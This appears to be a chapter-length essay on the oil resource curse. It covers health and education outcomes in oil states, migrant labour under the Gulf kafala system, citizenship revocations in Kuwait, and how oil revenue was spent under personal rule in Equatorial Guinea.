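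Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in 2013 that oil revenue increased reported education spending in Brazil's municipalities, but they found no evidence that schools improved as a result. Budget totals also don't show who benefits. In Angola, according to Cockx and Francken's *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (2014), the rich had highly subsidized private health care while the rural poor had little access to health care of any kind.

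Many researchers measure spending as a share of national income, which makes oil states look less generous than they are. A country that spends 5 percent of an income of $5,000 per person on health spends $250 per person. If oil raises income to $20,000 per person and the share falls to 2 percent, the country spends $400 per person, 60 percent more than before.

### Findings of harm

*Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (Thorvaldur Gylfason, 2000) compares countries by the share of their national wealth held as natural capital. Across 90 countries, a share 18 percentage points higher was associated with public education spending that was lower by 1 percent of national income. A share 5 points higher was associated with secondary enrollment about 10 points lower across 91 countries, and with about one year less of expected schooling for girls across 52.

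These large differences are not mainly about oil. Natural capital includes farmland and forest, so it makes up a large share of wealth in poor farming countries. National wealth also includes the value of people's skills, so educating people well is enough to lower the share that comes from natural capital. When Gylfason adjusted for countries' incomes in 1965, the difference in enrollment shrank by about half. He also left out Saudi Arabia because of problems with its growth data.

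Ji Yeon Hong (2017) found that dictatorships with more oil spent less on health and education between 1972 and 2008. Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, likewise found that autocracy and dependence on resources together lowered education spending, with slight evidence that they also raised spending on social protection, such as pensions and benefits. This pattern would make sense for a ruler who wants people to be content but has little use for their skills.

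Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, studied 167 countries and found that those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths before age five. He attributes this to petroleum revenue, which gives governments less incentive to improve child health. Tadadjeu, Njangang and colleagues (2021), in *Natural resources, child mortality and governance quality in African countries*, found that resource rents raised child mortality across 50 African countries between 1996 and 2018, though less where governments were more honest and effective. They found this effect for oil, gas and mineral rents but not for forest rents.

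Tadadjeu and colleagues measure rents as a share of the economy, so a country can score high because the rest of its economy is poor. Their leading examples, Nigeria and Angola, also differ more than the researchers suggest. In 2018, 120 of every thousand children in Nigeria died before age five, compared with an average of 78 in sub-Saharan Africa. Angola lost 77, about the same as countries with much less oil. That is a bad result for a country with Angola's income, but it is hardly evidence that Angolan children would have been safer without oil.

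### Choosing the comparison

Oxfam's *Extractive Sectors and the Poor* (2002) concluded that living standards in oil and mineral states were lower than they should be given those countries' incomes. According to Eibl and Hertog, most studies that find harm make the same kind of comparison by controlling for income per head. An invented example shows how much the findings depend on this choice.

| Country | Income per head | Child deaths per thousand |
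|---|---|---|
| Oil country | $20,000 | 70 |
| The same country if it had no oil | $5,000 | 100 |
| Country that grew rich without oil | $20,000 | 15 |

Researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether oil is harmful, because they make different comparisons. Suppose 70 of every thousand children die in an oil state, 15 die in other countries with similar incomes, and 100 would have died in the same state without oil. A researcher who controls for income compares 70 with 15 and concludes that oil is harmful, while one who asks what would have happened without oil compares 70 with 100 and concludes that oil saved 30 children in every thousand.

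The comparison with 100 shows whether oil made people better or worse off. Controlling for income gives the wrong answer, because the higher income is itself a result of the oil. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2015) estimated the effects of oil using the location of sedimentary basins, the geological formations where oil can form, because governments cannot influence where these basins lie. It found that oil production raised income per head but weakened democracy and reduced tax revenue as a share of the economy.

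Comparing the country's 70 deaths per thousand children with the 15 in other countries at its income level shows whether it gets as much health from its income as they do. This matters for the neglect prediction because a ruler whose country has so many more deaths could clearly do more. But the gap of 55 does not measure neglect alone. A country without oil usually needs healthy and educated workers to reach $20,000 per person, so it has good schools and clinics before it becomes rich. An oil country can reach that income within a few years, which is less time than it takes to train doctors.

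Researchers who control only for conditions that existed before the oil tend to find benefits. Tadadjeu and colleagues report that Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil, Growth, and Health*, found that oil reduced infant mortality in a sample of 150 countries. Pineda and Rodriguez (2010), in *Curse or Blessing?*, found that countries with abundant resources made larger gains on the United Nations' Human Development Index between 1970 and 2005. The index combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so a gain on it is weaker evidence of better health than a fall in infant deaths.

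However, nobody can observe the same country without its oil, and comparing it before and after the discovery is misleading because child mortality has fallen almost everywhere since the 1960s as vaccines and cheap treatments spread. In the invented country, deaths fell from 100 to 70 per thousand after oil was discovered, but if they would have fallen to 60 without oil, then oil did harm. Wigley's finding that petroleum-poor countries made faster progress is therefore a serious challenge to the optimists, unless it too comes from treating oil states as though they had earned their income in the ordinary way.

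In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, the economist Brock Smith (2013) tried to estimate the effects of resource discoveries. He studied 17 countries that had produced almost no oil or gas per person in 1950 and later became rich in oil, gas or, in Botswana's case, diamonds. He compared changes in these countries with changes in others in the same region that stayed resource-poor. Income per head rose about 36 percent relative to the resource-poor countries. In the newly resource-rich countries outside the OECD, average schooling rose by an extra 0.89 years, and infant mortality fell by an extra 11 deaths per thousand births.

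The schooling result is the more convincing of the two. The newly rich countries began to pull ahead only once they were extracting oil, and their lead grew to about 1.2 years of schooling by the end of the period Smith studied. Their advantage in infant mortality began before extraction, so oil may not have caused it, and the estimate was only marginally significant. Smith's method also excludes countries that already produced oil in 1950, such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. His data measure years in school, not what children learned.

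### What Gulf citizens learn

Children in the Gulf monarchies spend about as long in school as children in many rich countries, but they learn much less. The World Bank combines the two in a single figure:

learning-adjusted years = expected years of school × test score / 625

The World Bank adjusts expected years of school for how much children learn, measured against a score of 625, which represents advanced achievement on international tests. In its 2020 figures, a child in Kuwait could expect 12.0 years of school, but the average score was 383, so these amounted to 7.4 learning-adjusted years. In Saudi Arabia, the adjustment reduced 12.4 years to 7.9. Vietnam is also an autocracy and has a small fraction of Kuwait's income per head, but its 12.9 years fell only to 10.7.

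In the OECD's PISA tests of 2022, 15-year-olds in Saudi Arabia averaged 389 in mathematics, against 472 across the OECD. Thirty percent reached what the OECD regards as basic competence, compared with 69 percent across its members. Qatar averaged 414 and the United Arab Emirates 431, but these averages overstate how well citizens' children did, because more than half of the pupils tested there came from immigrant families. Those pupils, many of them in private schools, scored well above citizens' children.

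The health of Gulf citizens looks better, at least at the start of life. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, fewer than 10 children in a thousand die before age five. Adult health is less impressive. A 2012 survey of Qatari citizens aged 18 to 64 found that 41 percent were obese and 17 percent had diabetes. A high diabetes rate is poor evidence of bad medical care, because good clinics find more cases and keep patients alive longer. Diet and inactivity probably explain these figures better than the quality of Qatar's hospitals does.

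Money has done more for child survival in the Gulf than for learning. This may be because vaccinating a child takes a few minutes and works whether or not anyone cares about the result, while teaching a child mathematics takes years of effort from both the teacher and the pupil.

### Weak demand or guaranteed jobs

One explanation for the poor test scores is the argument from need. A ruler whose income comes from oil, and whose companies can hire engineers from abroad, gains little from skilled citizens, so he may not insist that schools teach well. Another explanation is that pupils have little reason to study when they expect a secure government job whatever they learn. If guaranteed jobs are the cause, learning should improve where a government stops offering them, even if its oil income stays the same.

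Gulf rulers have acted as though they care about schools. In 2001, Qatar's emir brought in RAND, an American research organization, to redesign the country's school system, which suggests that he wanted pupils to learn. He may have expected to need skilled citizens once gas no longer paid for everything. Qatar's average PISA mathematics score rose from 318 in 2006 to 414 in 2022, though part of the rise came from a growing share of immigrant pupils.

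In international mathematics tests in 2019, eighth graders in Bahrain averaged 481 and those in Kuwait 403. Bahrain has much less oil per citizen, and more of its citizens work for private companies. This gives Bahraini pupils a stronger reason to study and their rulers a stronger reason to teach them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the higher scores.

Comparing girls with boys is more useful, because they live under the same ruler. Girls in Oman and Bahrain clearly outscored boys in the 2019 tests. Natasha Ridge, who has studied Gulf schools, argues that boys can get well-paid jobs in the army or police with little education, while women generally need qualifications for the jobs open to them, such as teaching. That supports the view that guaranteed jobs weaken the incentive to study. But girls also outscore boys in Jordan, which has almost no oil, and Gulf schools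 mostly teach the sexes separately, so girls may instead be doing better because they have better teachers.

Test scores in Jordan and Morocco also cast doubt on how much of the problem comes from oil. In 2022, 15-year-olds averaged 361 in mathematics in Jordan and 365 in Morocco, both below Saudi Arabia. Saudi pupils do badly for their country's income but fairly well for their region, the same pattern as the deaths in the invented example. Guaranteed jobs probably explain more of the Gulf's weak learning than indifferent rulers do, but teaching methods shared with oil-poor Arab countries may explain some of it.

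### The average and the spread around it

On average, oil states have worse health and less schooling than other countries with the same income. The evidence is fairly strong, although the gap partly reflects how quickly oil can raise income. Oil states have probably done somewhat better than they would have without oil, but fewer studies support this conclusion, and it relies on guesses about how they would have developed. Both average effects are small compared with the differences among oil states.

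Smith's results vary widely from country to country. He compared each country that became resource-rich with a blend of similar countries that stayed resource-poor. Of the eight developing countries with usable schooling data, five did better than their blends, with Gabon and Botswana far ahead. Two did about the same, and one fell almost two years behind. Infant mortality ended up lower than in the blend in six of 11 countries, higher in three and about the same in two. In Gylfason's data, natural capital accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in education spending.

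Differences within a country can be just as large. The national death rate can fall while oil spills kill infants in some villages. Turkmenistan's president ordered hospitals outside the capital to close when the country had plenty of gas income.

An average is also a poor basis for predicting what a particular ruler will do. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil wealth per person, but in Eibl and Hertog's figures for 2010, Equatorial Guinea had about 100 more early deaths per thousand.

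## Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf

National averages for the Gulf monarchies hide a sharp division between citizens and foreigners. Foreigners build the towers, drive the buses and look after many of the children, while most employed citizens have government jobs, some of which involve little work. Yet most foreigners have few rights and depend heavily on their employers' goodwill. They would be the better protected group if rulers protected people according to how much they needed their labor.

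### Membership and usefulness

Membership means having a recognized right to stay in the country, whether or not one works, and to a share of what the state provides. Usefulness means supplying something that a ruler or an employer wants, such as labor. In most countries the same people have both, which makes it hard to tell which one protects them. A Danish nurse is useful because she treats patients and pays tax, but she is also a citizen, and Denmark would still pay for her medical care if she never worked again.

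In the Gulf, citizens and workers are largely separate groups. According to rounded official figures from the mid-2020s, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about 70 percent in Kuwait, just over half in Bahrain and a little over two-fifths in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their share of the workforce is even higher, at about 95 percent in Qatar and three-quarters in Saudi Arabia, because many come without their families. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia Falls Short Respecting Migrants’ Rights* (2024) puts migrants at about 80 percent of the Saudi private-sector workforce. Yet migrants remain largely outside the welfare system and have little prospect of citizenship, which migration scholars call "differential exclusion", according to South First's *Kafala out, contracts in*.

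*The Wages of Oil* (Herb 2014) reports that about 90 percent of working citizens in Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates worked for the state or its companies. The private share was higher in Kuwait, at about 20 percent, but the state paid part of many of those workers' salaries. The number of citizens the state hired depended on how many had graduated, whether or not ministries had work for them.

These figures are old, and Gulf governments have since tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs. Citizens still run the ministries and serve in the police and army, so rulers need some of them. But the economy depends far more on foreigners than on citizens.

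### How kafala works

Kafala, the Gulf sponsorship system, ties a migrant's legal residence to an employer. Its rules differ between countries and have changed over time, but its traditional form gives the employer power at every stage of a migrant's stay.

A Nepali man who wants a warehouse job in Riyadh usually starts with a recruiter at home and has to borrow money to pay the recruiter's fee, which is often illegal. After an Amnesty International investigation in 2023, Amazon repaid more than $2.45 million to 1,180 contract workers at its Saudi sites, according to Libnanews' *Amazon in Saudi Arabia* (2026). That is an average of about $2,080, more than seven months' pay at Qatar's minimum wage. A worker who owes that much cannot afford to go home if the job is worse than the recruiter promised.

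A migrant worker's right to be in a Gulf country depends on the employer who sponsors his visa. After he arrives, the employer has to obtain and renew his residence permit. If the employer lets it lapse, the worker becomes an illegal resident and risks arrest, even though he could not have renewed it himself. Many employers also take workers' passports, although this is illegal.

Under the traditional rules, a migrant worker cannot change jobs without his sponsor's consent, so another company cannot hire him away with better pay. He may also need an exit permit to leave the country. If his employer stops paying him, he may be unable to work for someone else or go home.

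If he walks out anyway, the employer can report him for absconding. He may then lose his legal status, and the police can detain and deport him. Some employers make false reports against workers who ask for unpaid wages, because a man in detention has little chance of pursuing his claim. Sponsorship also saves the state some money on migration control, since employers do much of the monitoring.

Amnesty International interviewed 24 Indian and Nepali contract workers for a follow-up study. Some spent months without work after Amazon no longer wanted them, while still tied to the companies that had supplied them, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s migrant workers still exploited in Saudi*. One waited three months to return to India and relied on colleagues for food. Amnesty acknowledges that the sample was not statistically representative. Amazon replied that its suppliers must pay outstanding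 wages and either look for another job for these workers or pay for their trip home.

### Pay, abuse and deaths

Domestic workers are especially exposed to abuse because they live in their employer's house, where labor inspectors rarely go. *20-hour days, 2 hours' sleep* (Beltran, 2026) reports on Amnesty International's March 2026 interviews with 19 Filipino women who had worked in Saudi homes. The women described extremely long hours, confinement and sexual violence. One woman's workday began at six in the morning and lasted 20 hours, and her employers kept waking her during the night for more chores. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common such treatment is, but Amnesty had earlier heard nearly identical accounts from Kenyan women in Saudi Arabia, which suggests that the problem goes beyond a few cruel families.

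The number of migrants who die because of their work is much harder to establish. In 2021 the *Guardian* reported that more than 6,500 people from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar in the decade after it won the right to host the World Cup. The total covered deaths from any cause and in any job, but many people took it as the number killed building stadiums. The tournament's organizers had recorded 37 deaths among stadium workers and classed only three as work-related.

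Qatar's government replied that the total was normal for a migrant population of that size and makeup. More than a million people from these countries lived in Qatar, so 6,500 deaths in ten years is less than one death per thousand people a year, below the usual rate for young men in South Asia. But migrants have to pass medical tests before they come, and those who fall seriously ill often go home. Their death rate should be well below that of the countries they left, so the comparison doesn't show that their work was safe.

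The recorded causes of death don't show how many workers died because of their work either. Officials attributed most of these deaths to natural causes, such as heart or respiratory failure, often without an autopsy. If a healthy man of 30 collapses after a shift in extreme heat and his death certificate lists only heart failure, his death will not appear in any count of work deaths. The *Guardian*'s total is certainly much higher than the number of deaths caused by work, and the organizers' three is almost certainly too low for Qatar as a whole, since it covers only the stadiums. Qatari officials later reported 414 work-related deaths across the country between 2014 and 2020.

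Human Rights Watch found the same problem in Saudi Arabia. According to its *UN Experts Sound Alarm Over Saudi Arabia’s Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026), the authorities have wrongly recorded deaths from avoidable workplace accidents as natural and have neither investigated them nor compensated the families. Even when a family receives compensation, it may not cover the cost of bringing the body home. Middle East Eye's *Trade unions 36 countries protest against Saudi treatment migrant workers* describes a Bangladeshi man who was electrocuted. His employer offered compensation only if the family agreed to bury him in Saudi Arabia. They refused, borrowed more than $4,000 to bring his body home, and eventually received less than they had borrowed.

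### Qatar's reforms

International trade unions filed a complaint against Qatar in 2014 with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. The ILO closed the case three years later after Qatar promised reforms. By the end of 2020, Qatar had abolished exit permits for nearly all workers and passed laws that let them change jobs without their employer's consent. It had also set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals ($275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance for them.

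Kunti (2026), in *Qatar bis repetita*, calls these reforms largely cosmetic. Workers still face unpaid wages, recruitment fees and confiscated passports, and trade unions and strikes remain illegal. But the ILO reported that Qatar approved more than 300,000 job changes in the two years after the reform, which would have been impossible under the old rules. Kunti has reason to distrust the ILO on this subject, because it accepted $25 million from Qatar for its office there and relied on government statistics. Still, the reform probably helped many workers, even if others who wanted to leave could not.

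### Did Saudi Arabia abolish kafala?

In March 2021 Saudi Arabia let some migrants change jobs without their employer's consent, but only in narrow circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch. It also let them request an exit permit without the employer's permission, but still required the permit. Domestic workers and farm workers got neither right. In October 2024 the government added insurance against unpaid wages, but Amnesty International's *Insurance scheme for migrant workers falls short of protection against wage theft* criticizes its restrictive eligibility rules.

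In 2025 several news outlets reported that Saudi Arabia had gone much further. Deccan Chronicle's *Saudi Arabia Abolishes Kafala System*, for example, called the abolition a historic reform that would transform the lives of more than 10 million migrants. Walk Free (2025), an anti-slavery organization, described a new system based on contracts instead of sponsorship, but added "if implemented".

Evidence from 2026 suggests that kafala survived in Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch's *ILO* (2026), a joint statement by six rights groups in March, described the system as "largely intact" and noted that the government had recently cut the penalty for confiscating a worker's passport by more than two-thirds. In April UN human rights experts urged Saudi Arabia to abolish the system, which implies that it was still in place. Amnesty International's interviews with Amazon's contract workers, which ended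 in March, included people still waiting for permission to leave. These organizations are all critics of the Saudi government, but they describe specific rules and cases, and they say the government has offered no data showing that its reforms work.

African trade unions had filed their own ILO complaint against Saudi Arabia in June 2025. The ILO closed it in November 2026, after the government and workers' representatives agreed on a five-year reform program. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2026) calls the closure premature. The program covers recruitment, wages, safety and domestic workers' rights, according to Ahiuma-Young's *Saudi Arabia agrees to five-year labour reforms* (2026). The African unions think it does too little to protect workers' freedom to organize. Kunti reports that the program also provides for joint inspections, and argues that the unions gave up their best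 leverage by dropping the complaint.

Migrants in Qatar and Saudi Arabia seem to have gained more from outsiders' attention than from their value as workers. Gulf employers had relied on foreign labor for decades before these reforms, so migrants' usefulness does little to explain the timing. Qatar faced little scrutiny of how it treated migrants until it won the right to host the World Cup, and Saudi Arabia is due to host the tournament in 2034. Both governments made concessions when foreign unions, journalists and UN bodies threatened their reputations.

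### Who benefits from cheap migrants

Whether citizens benefit from migrant labor depends partly on how much oil money their government has. Herb calls Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates "extreme rentiers" and treats Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain as middling ones. In the extreme rentiers, citizens work for the state, so they rarely compete with migrants for jobs. Low-paid migrant labor doesn't reduce these citizens' wages, and it makes maids, drivers and shops inexpensive for them.

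These citizens may still object to becoming a small minority in their own country. Herb argues that they could do more about this in Kuwait, where an elected parliament could obstruct projects that brought in foreigners but did little for citizens. Rulers in the Emirates faced no such parliament and had business interests of their own, so they pursued rapid growth that depended on foreign labor.

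In the middling states, the government cannot afford a comfortable job for every citizen, so many have to look for private work and compete with migrants who will accept much lower pay. Herb blames government policy, because importing labor from very poor countries pushes down private wages, especially for less-skilled work. Rulers have to worry about both business owners, who benefit from cheap migrant labor, and citizens looking for work, who would prefer it to be scarcer or more expensive.

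Bahrain's government began charging employers a monthly fee of 10 dinars (about $27) for each foreign worker in 2008, and in 2009 it let migrants change jobs without their employer's consent. Both measures were meant to help Bahrainis find work by making it less of a saving to hire foreigners. In 2011, after protests damaged the economy, the government suspended the fee to help businesses.

A poorer Gulf government may therefore have a reason to improve migrants' rights even if it doesn't care about migrants themselves. A migrant who is free to change employers can demand higher pay, which makes it easier for citizens to compete with him. But the government can also protect citizens' jobs with hiring quotas and tighter border controls, which do nothing for migrants. According to the six rights groups, Saudi Arabia's own data show that its labor inspectors concentrate on enforcing hiring quotas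 for Saudis and controls against migrants.

### How secure membership is

Citizenship protects people only while the state recognizes it. Kuwait has long had a stateless population called the Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without". Many descend from families who did not register as citizens when the country introduced its nationality law in 1959. The government classes them as illegal residents. Most estimates put their number at about 100,000 or more, though official counts are lower.

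The Bidoon also show that serving as soldiers, one of the things a ruler most needs from people, does not guarantee citizenship. By most accounts they made up the bulk of the Kuwaiti army's ordinary soldiers before Iraq invaded in 1990. After the occupation, the government dismissed most of them from the army and police, accusing many of collaboration, and found other soldiers. It never gave most of the Bidoon citizenship.

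Since 2024 Kuwait has also withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people. The Newsroom Initiative, which monitors decrees in the official gazette, counted 71,059 cases by April 15, 2026, or about 4.6 percent of citizens, according to *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) by the human rights group ADHRB. ADHRB also cites an academic's estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people could be affected once spouses, children and grandchildren are included. *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) gives a lower count of more than 50,000 since September 2024. The withdrawals have continued, with 2,193 in one round in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and another 415 in October (The National, *Kuwait revokes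 citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026).

The government's stated reasons are fraud, dual nationality and what the minister in charge called "purchasing loyalties", according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Revokes 12,000 Citizenships in Three Months*. The minister's phrase suggests that earlier officials granted citizenship in return for political support. Kuwaiti law bars citizens from voluntarily acquiring a second nationality, and some people probably did obtain citizenship with false papers. Since December 2024 officials have been able to use DNA tests to check claims of descent. Anonymous sources cited in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* said that officials had taken samples by force.

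Many of the cases do not stem from fraud. Most concern foreign women who married Kuwaitis, according to *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities*, published by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights (GCHR). Some became stateless when they lost their citizenship. GCHR's *Citizens’ rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* records a March 2025 television interview in which the interior minister argued that naturalized citizens who live abroad and criticize prominent Kuwaitis deserve to lose their citizenship. In May 2026 the authorities withdrew citizenship from the 70-year-old father of the exiled dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri. GCHR's *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) quotes Al-Kathiri denying that his family had forged papers, held a second nationality or obtained citizenship by naturalization.

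Money could also be a motive. If 4.6 percent of citizens lose their benefits, the same oil income provides about 5 percent more for each remaining citizen. The arithmetic resembles that of Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's model of mass killing, though Kuwait has not killed these people and there is no direct evidence that it wanted to save money. Still, a government can have a reason to exclude someone with a claim on oil income, while a migrant who receives no benefits costs it little.

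### Useful but replaceable

The treatment of migrants is strong evidence that being useful does not protect people, though an employer can need workers without needing any particular one. Suppose a laborer costs a company $300 a month and brings in $600. If the company can replace him within two weeks at a cost of $200, losing him costs it only $350. If finding a replacement took a year, the company would lose at least $3,600 and have a much stronger reason to keep him healthy and willing to stay. The Gulf is closer to the first case, because new workers pay their own recruitment fees and sponsorship makes it hard for current workers to leave for a competitor.

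If replaceability explains how employers treat migrants, foreigners with rare skills should do better, and they generally do. Petroleum engineers and surgeons also need sponsors, but they earn high salaries because they have good offers elsewhere. Even so, rare skills do not make citizenship secure. GCHR's list of people who lost Kuwaiti citizenship includes Muthana Al-Sartawi, a joint surgeon who had received it on merit and patented a technique for knee replacement.

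Citizens' comfortable position is weaker evidence against the argument from need. Rulers may not need much labor from citizens, but they do need their acquiescence, and citizens are harder to remove than migrants. When foreign workers strike, a government can break the strike by deporting the leaders, as Gulf governments have done. Citizens who protest usually stay in the country, where they have relatives in the army and the ministries.

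It is hard to tell how far fear of unrest explains why Emirati rulers treat their citizens so well. Citizens number only about a million and have hardly protested in decades, yet they receive some of the most generous benefits in the world. Those benefits may be keeping them quiet. The rulers may also feel obliged to look after people they share tribal and family ties with, and they can easily afford to support so few.

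Kuwait's mass withdrawals of citizenship give some support to the view that citizens are safe only while they can resist. The withdrawals began in earnest after the emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and they have most affected foreign-born wives, who have no tribe or family of their own in Kuwait to defend them. But the October 2026 round also included a billionaire, so the government was not picking only people without money or connections. Those who lost their citizenship also lost their protection against deportation, which makes them easier to silence or remove if they cause trouble.

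## Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan under personal rule

Gulf rulers have mostly shared oil money with their citizens. Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony on the west coast of Africa, and Turkmenistan, a former Soviet republic north of Iran, also depend on oil and gas, but their rulers have done far less for their people. In both countries, one man has usually decided what to do with the money.

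### One man and his relatives

A personalist ruler controls appointments and policy himself. Kuwait's emir, by contrast, belongs to a large ruling family whose senior members run ministries and expect a say in the succession. A ruling party has local officials who expect jobs and budgets for their districts. An emir or a party leader has to share rents with people who could otherwise remove him and who have their own followers to look after. A personalist ruler also has to pay his helpers, but he can dismiss them at will.

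Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. He appoints and dismisses ministers, judges and governors and leads the armed forces, according to a US State Department description in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004). Many of his top officials are relatives, and in Turkmenistan a son succeeded his father as president in 2022. Both countries look a little like dynasties, except that these relatives mostly owe their positions to the president and have little power of their own. Obiang himself, however, came to power by overthrowing his uncle.

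Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan are among the worst-governed countries that live on rents, and researchers often choose them for that reason. They show that a ruler with large rents can neglect most of his people for decades and stay in power, so rents don't always lead rulers to buy people off. They can't show how common this is, and they are poor evidence about causes because both have combined rents, personal rule and a weak opposition.

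### Macías and the coup of 1979

The worst period in Equatorial Guinea's history came before it had any oil income. Francisco Macías Nguema became president at independence in 1968 and suspended all civil liberties after a coup attempt the next year. According to Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven*, his government routinely arrested, tortured or killed members of the elite it suspected of disloyalty. He outlawed private education, closed every newspaper and banned the word "intellectual". By 1979 about a third of the country's 300,000 people had gone into exile, and observers believed he had killed at least 20,000 more. These are rough estimates, since Macías also banned the collection of statistics.

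Macías terrorized Equatorial Guinea even though its economy depended on workers. At independence, income per head was among the highest in sub-Saharan Africa, thanks to cocoa and coffee plantations that relied mainly on Nigerian labor. When Nigeria took its citizens home in the mid-1970s, Macías forced his own people to work on the plantations, but the economy still collapsed. He received some aid from communist governments, though far less than an oil income would have provided. Like the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, he did not need rents to terrorize his people.

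Obiang, then vice-minister of the armed forces, deposed Macías on August 3, 1979, and had him executed. The new government reopened schools and restored public utilities, and child mortality and life expectancy began to improve. It also misused money from abroad. Between 1985 and 1990, the World Bank lent money to cocoa and coffee farmers through a $9.3 million project. Robert Klitgaard, an economist working in the country at the time, wrote that the government nationalized the best cocoa farms and gave them to members of the elite, including the president. Many of the new owners spent the loans on themselves and never repaid them.

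### Where the oil money went

In 1991, before oil had any real effect, Equatorial Guinea's economy produced $132 million. The large Zafiro oil field began production in 1996. The government took in about $25 billion in oil revenue from 2000 to 2008 and another $20 billion from 2009 to 2013.

Much of the early oil money passed through Riggs Bank in Washington, which held more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit for the government, its officials and their families. Oil companies paid into an account where withdrawals required the signatures of Obiang and either his son or his nephew. Two investment accounts needed only Obiang's signature. At times, they and a linked account held as much as $500 million. These rules gave one family control over the country's main income, though they do not prove theft, since a president may properly sign for government money.

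Between 2000 and 2002, Riggs Bank accepted nearly $13 million in cash for accounts that Obiang and his wife controlled. It also wired more than $35 million from the country's oil account to two companies it knew nothing about. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had reason to believe that Obiang owned at least part of one of them. When the bank asked him about the transfers, he replied only that they were authorized. Riggs pleaded guilty in 2005 to failing to report suspicious transactions, and the US Department of Justice said the bank had significantly mishandled the Equatorial Guinea accounts.

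Courts have since examined the spending of the president's eldest son, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, known as Teodorín, who became vice president in 2016. French prosecutors alleged that €110 million had gone from the treasury to his personal accounts. A Paris court convicted him in 2017 of laundering embezzled money, and France's highest court rejected his final appeal in 2021. He was also accused in an American case of telling a construction company to send Equatorial Guinea's government inflated bills and pass him much of the proceeds. He settled that case in 2014 by agreeing to forfeit $30 million, so no American court ruled on the allegation.

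### Buildings instead of nurses

The government built roads, ports, airports and public buildings on a large scale, so it didn't steal or hide all the money. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025) estimates that the country's stock of such assets grew more than a hundredfold between 1995 and 2020. But the government spent very little on the people who would have to staff clinics and schools.

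In 2011, Equatorial Guinea's government spent about $140 million on education, or 3 percent of its total spending, and $92 million on health, or 2 percent. Countries with similar incomes spent about 14 percent of their budgets on each, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Human Rights Watch. In the first half of that year, the public investment program spent more on sports than on health, education and drinking water combined.

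Construction took 81 percent of Equatorial Guinea's budget between 2009 and 2013, against an average of about 30 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. This may be partly because a budget rule reserved oil revenue for physical investment and left taxes to pay for running costs, such as salaries and medicines. According to the World Bank, the rule was meant to preserve some of the oil wealth for future generations. But the government was collecting about $4 billion a year from oil and gas and only $400 million from taxes and other sources, so even if loosely applied, the rule would leave clinics short of nurses. Construction also benefited the elite, because companies owned by the president's family and senior officials won large public contracts.

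The most expensive project was Oyala, a new capital in the jungle about 65 kilometers from Obiang's home town, with a planned cost of $8 billion. Obiang explained in 2012 that the country's two main cities were on the coast, where he was vulnerable to a coup. The government budgeted Oyala as public investment, though it was partly meant to protect him.

By UN estimates, deaths in childbirth in Equatorial Guinea fell from 1,050 per 100,000 live births in 1995 to 342 in 2015, faster than in most of the region. The early World Bank judgment that oil had had "no impact on the country's dismal social indicators", quoted in Human Rights Watch (2013), is therefore too sweeping for the whole period. But the reported rate of tuberculosis vaccination for young children fell from 99 percent in 1997 to 35 percent in 2015, and about 42 percent of primary-school-age children were out of school in 2012.

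All these figures are doubtful, including the population. International estimates put it at 845,000 in 2015, while the government claimed 1.2 million for that year and had earlier claimed 1.6 million for 2012. The IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* now gives 1.683 million. Income per head in 2012 was $24,304 if the country had about 780,000 people, but only about $12,000 if it had 1.6 million. Oil wealth per person, which made the comparison with Oman striking, would also be smaller with the larger population. Budget shares do not depend on the population, so they are better evidence of neglect, though the budget omits an unknown amount of spending.

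Other official figures conflict or change too fast to be credible. Human Rights Watch found no improvement since 1995 in access to safe water, but also quotes an IMF judgment that access had improved markedly. In the World Bank's figures, average schooling rose from 5.9 years in 2019 to about 8 in 2022. Such averages usually cover adults and change slowly, so the increase probably reflects a change in the data more than better schools.

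### Falling output and the protests on Annobón

Equatorial Guinea's oil is running down. Its economy is smaller than in 2005 and shrank by an estimated 6.4 percent in 2025, according to the IMF's *Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026). Nearly half the population is poor by the national standard, and fewer than one worker in five has a formal job, according to the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion*.

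If rulers look after the people whose taxes they need, the government should treat people better as its oil income falls. It is trying harder to collect taxes, and its revenue from sources other than oil and gas rose 17 percent in the first half of 2025. But social spending fell from 2.3 percent of GDP in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2024. This is a weak test so far, because oil and gas still provided about four-fifths of revenue in 2024.

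The government seems to care about some kinds of discontent. It had promised the IMF it would raise fuel prices in 2025, and planned to compensate taxi drivers so that they would not raise fares. When one of the two drivers' groups said it would raise them anyway, the government postponed the fuel price increase and halved it. It also abolished fares on public school buses. An IMF program that calls for protecting the poor may have influenced these decisions, but a ruler completely indifferent to his people would have had no reason to worry about taxi fares.

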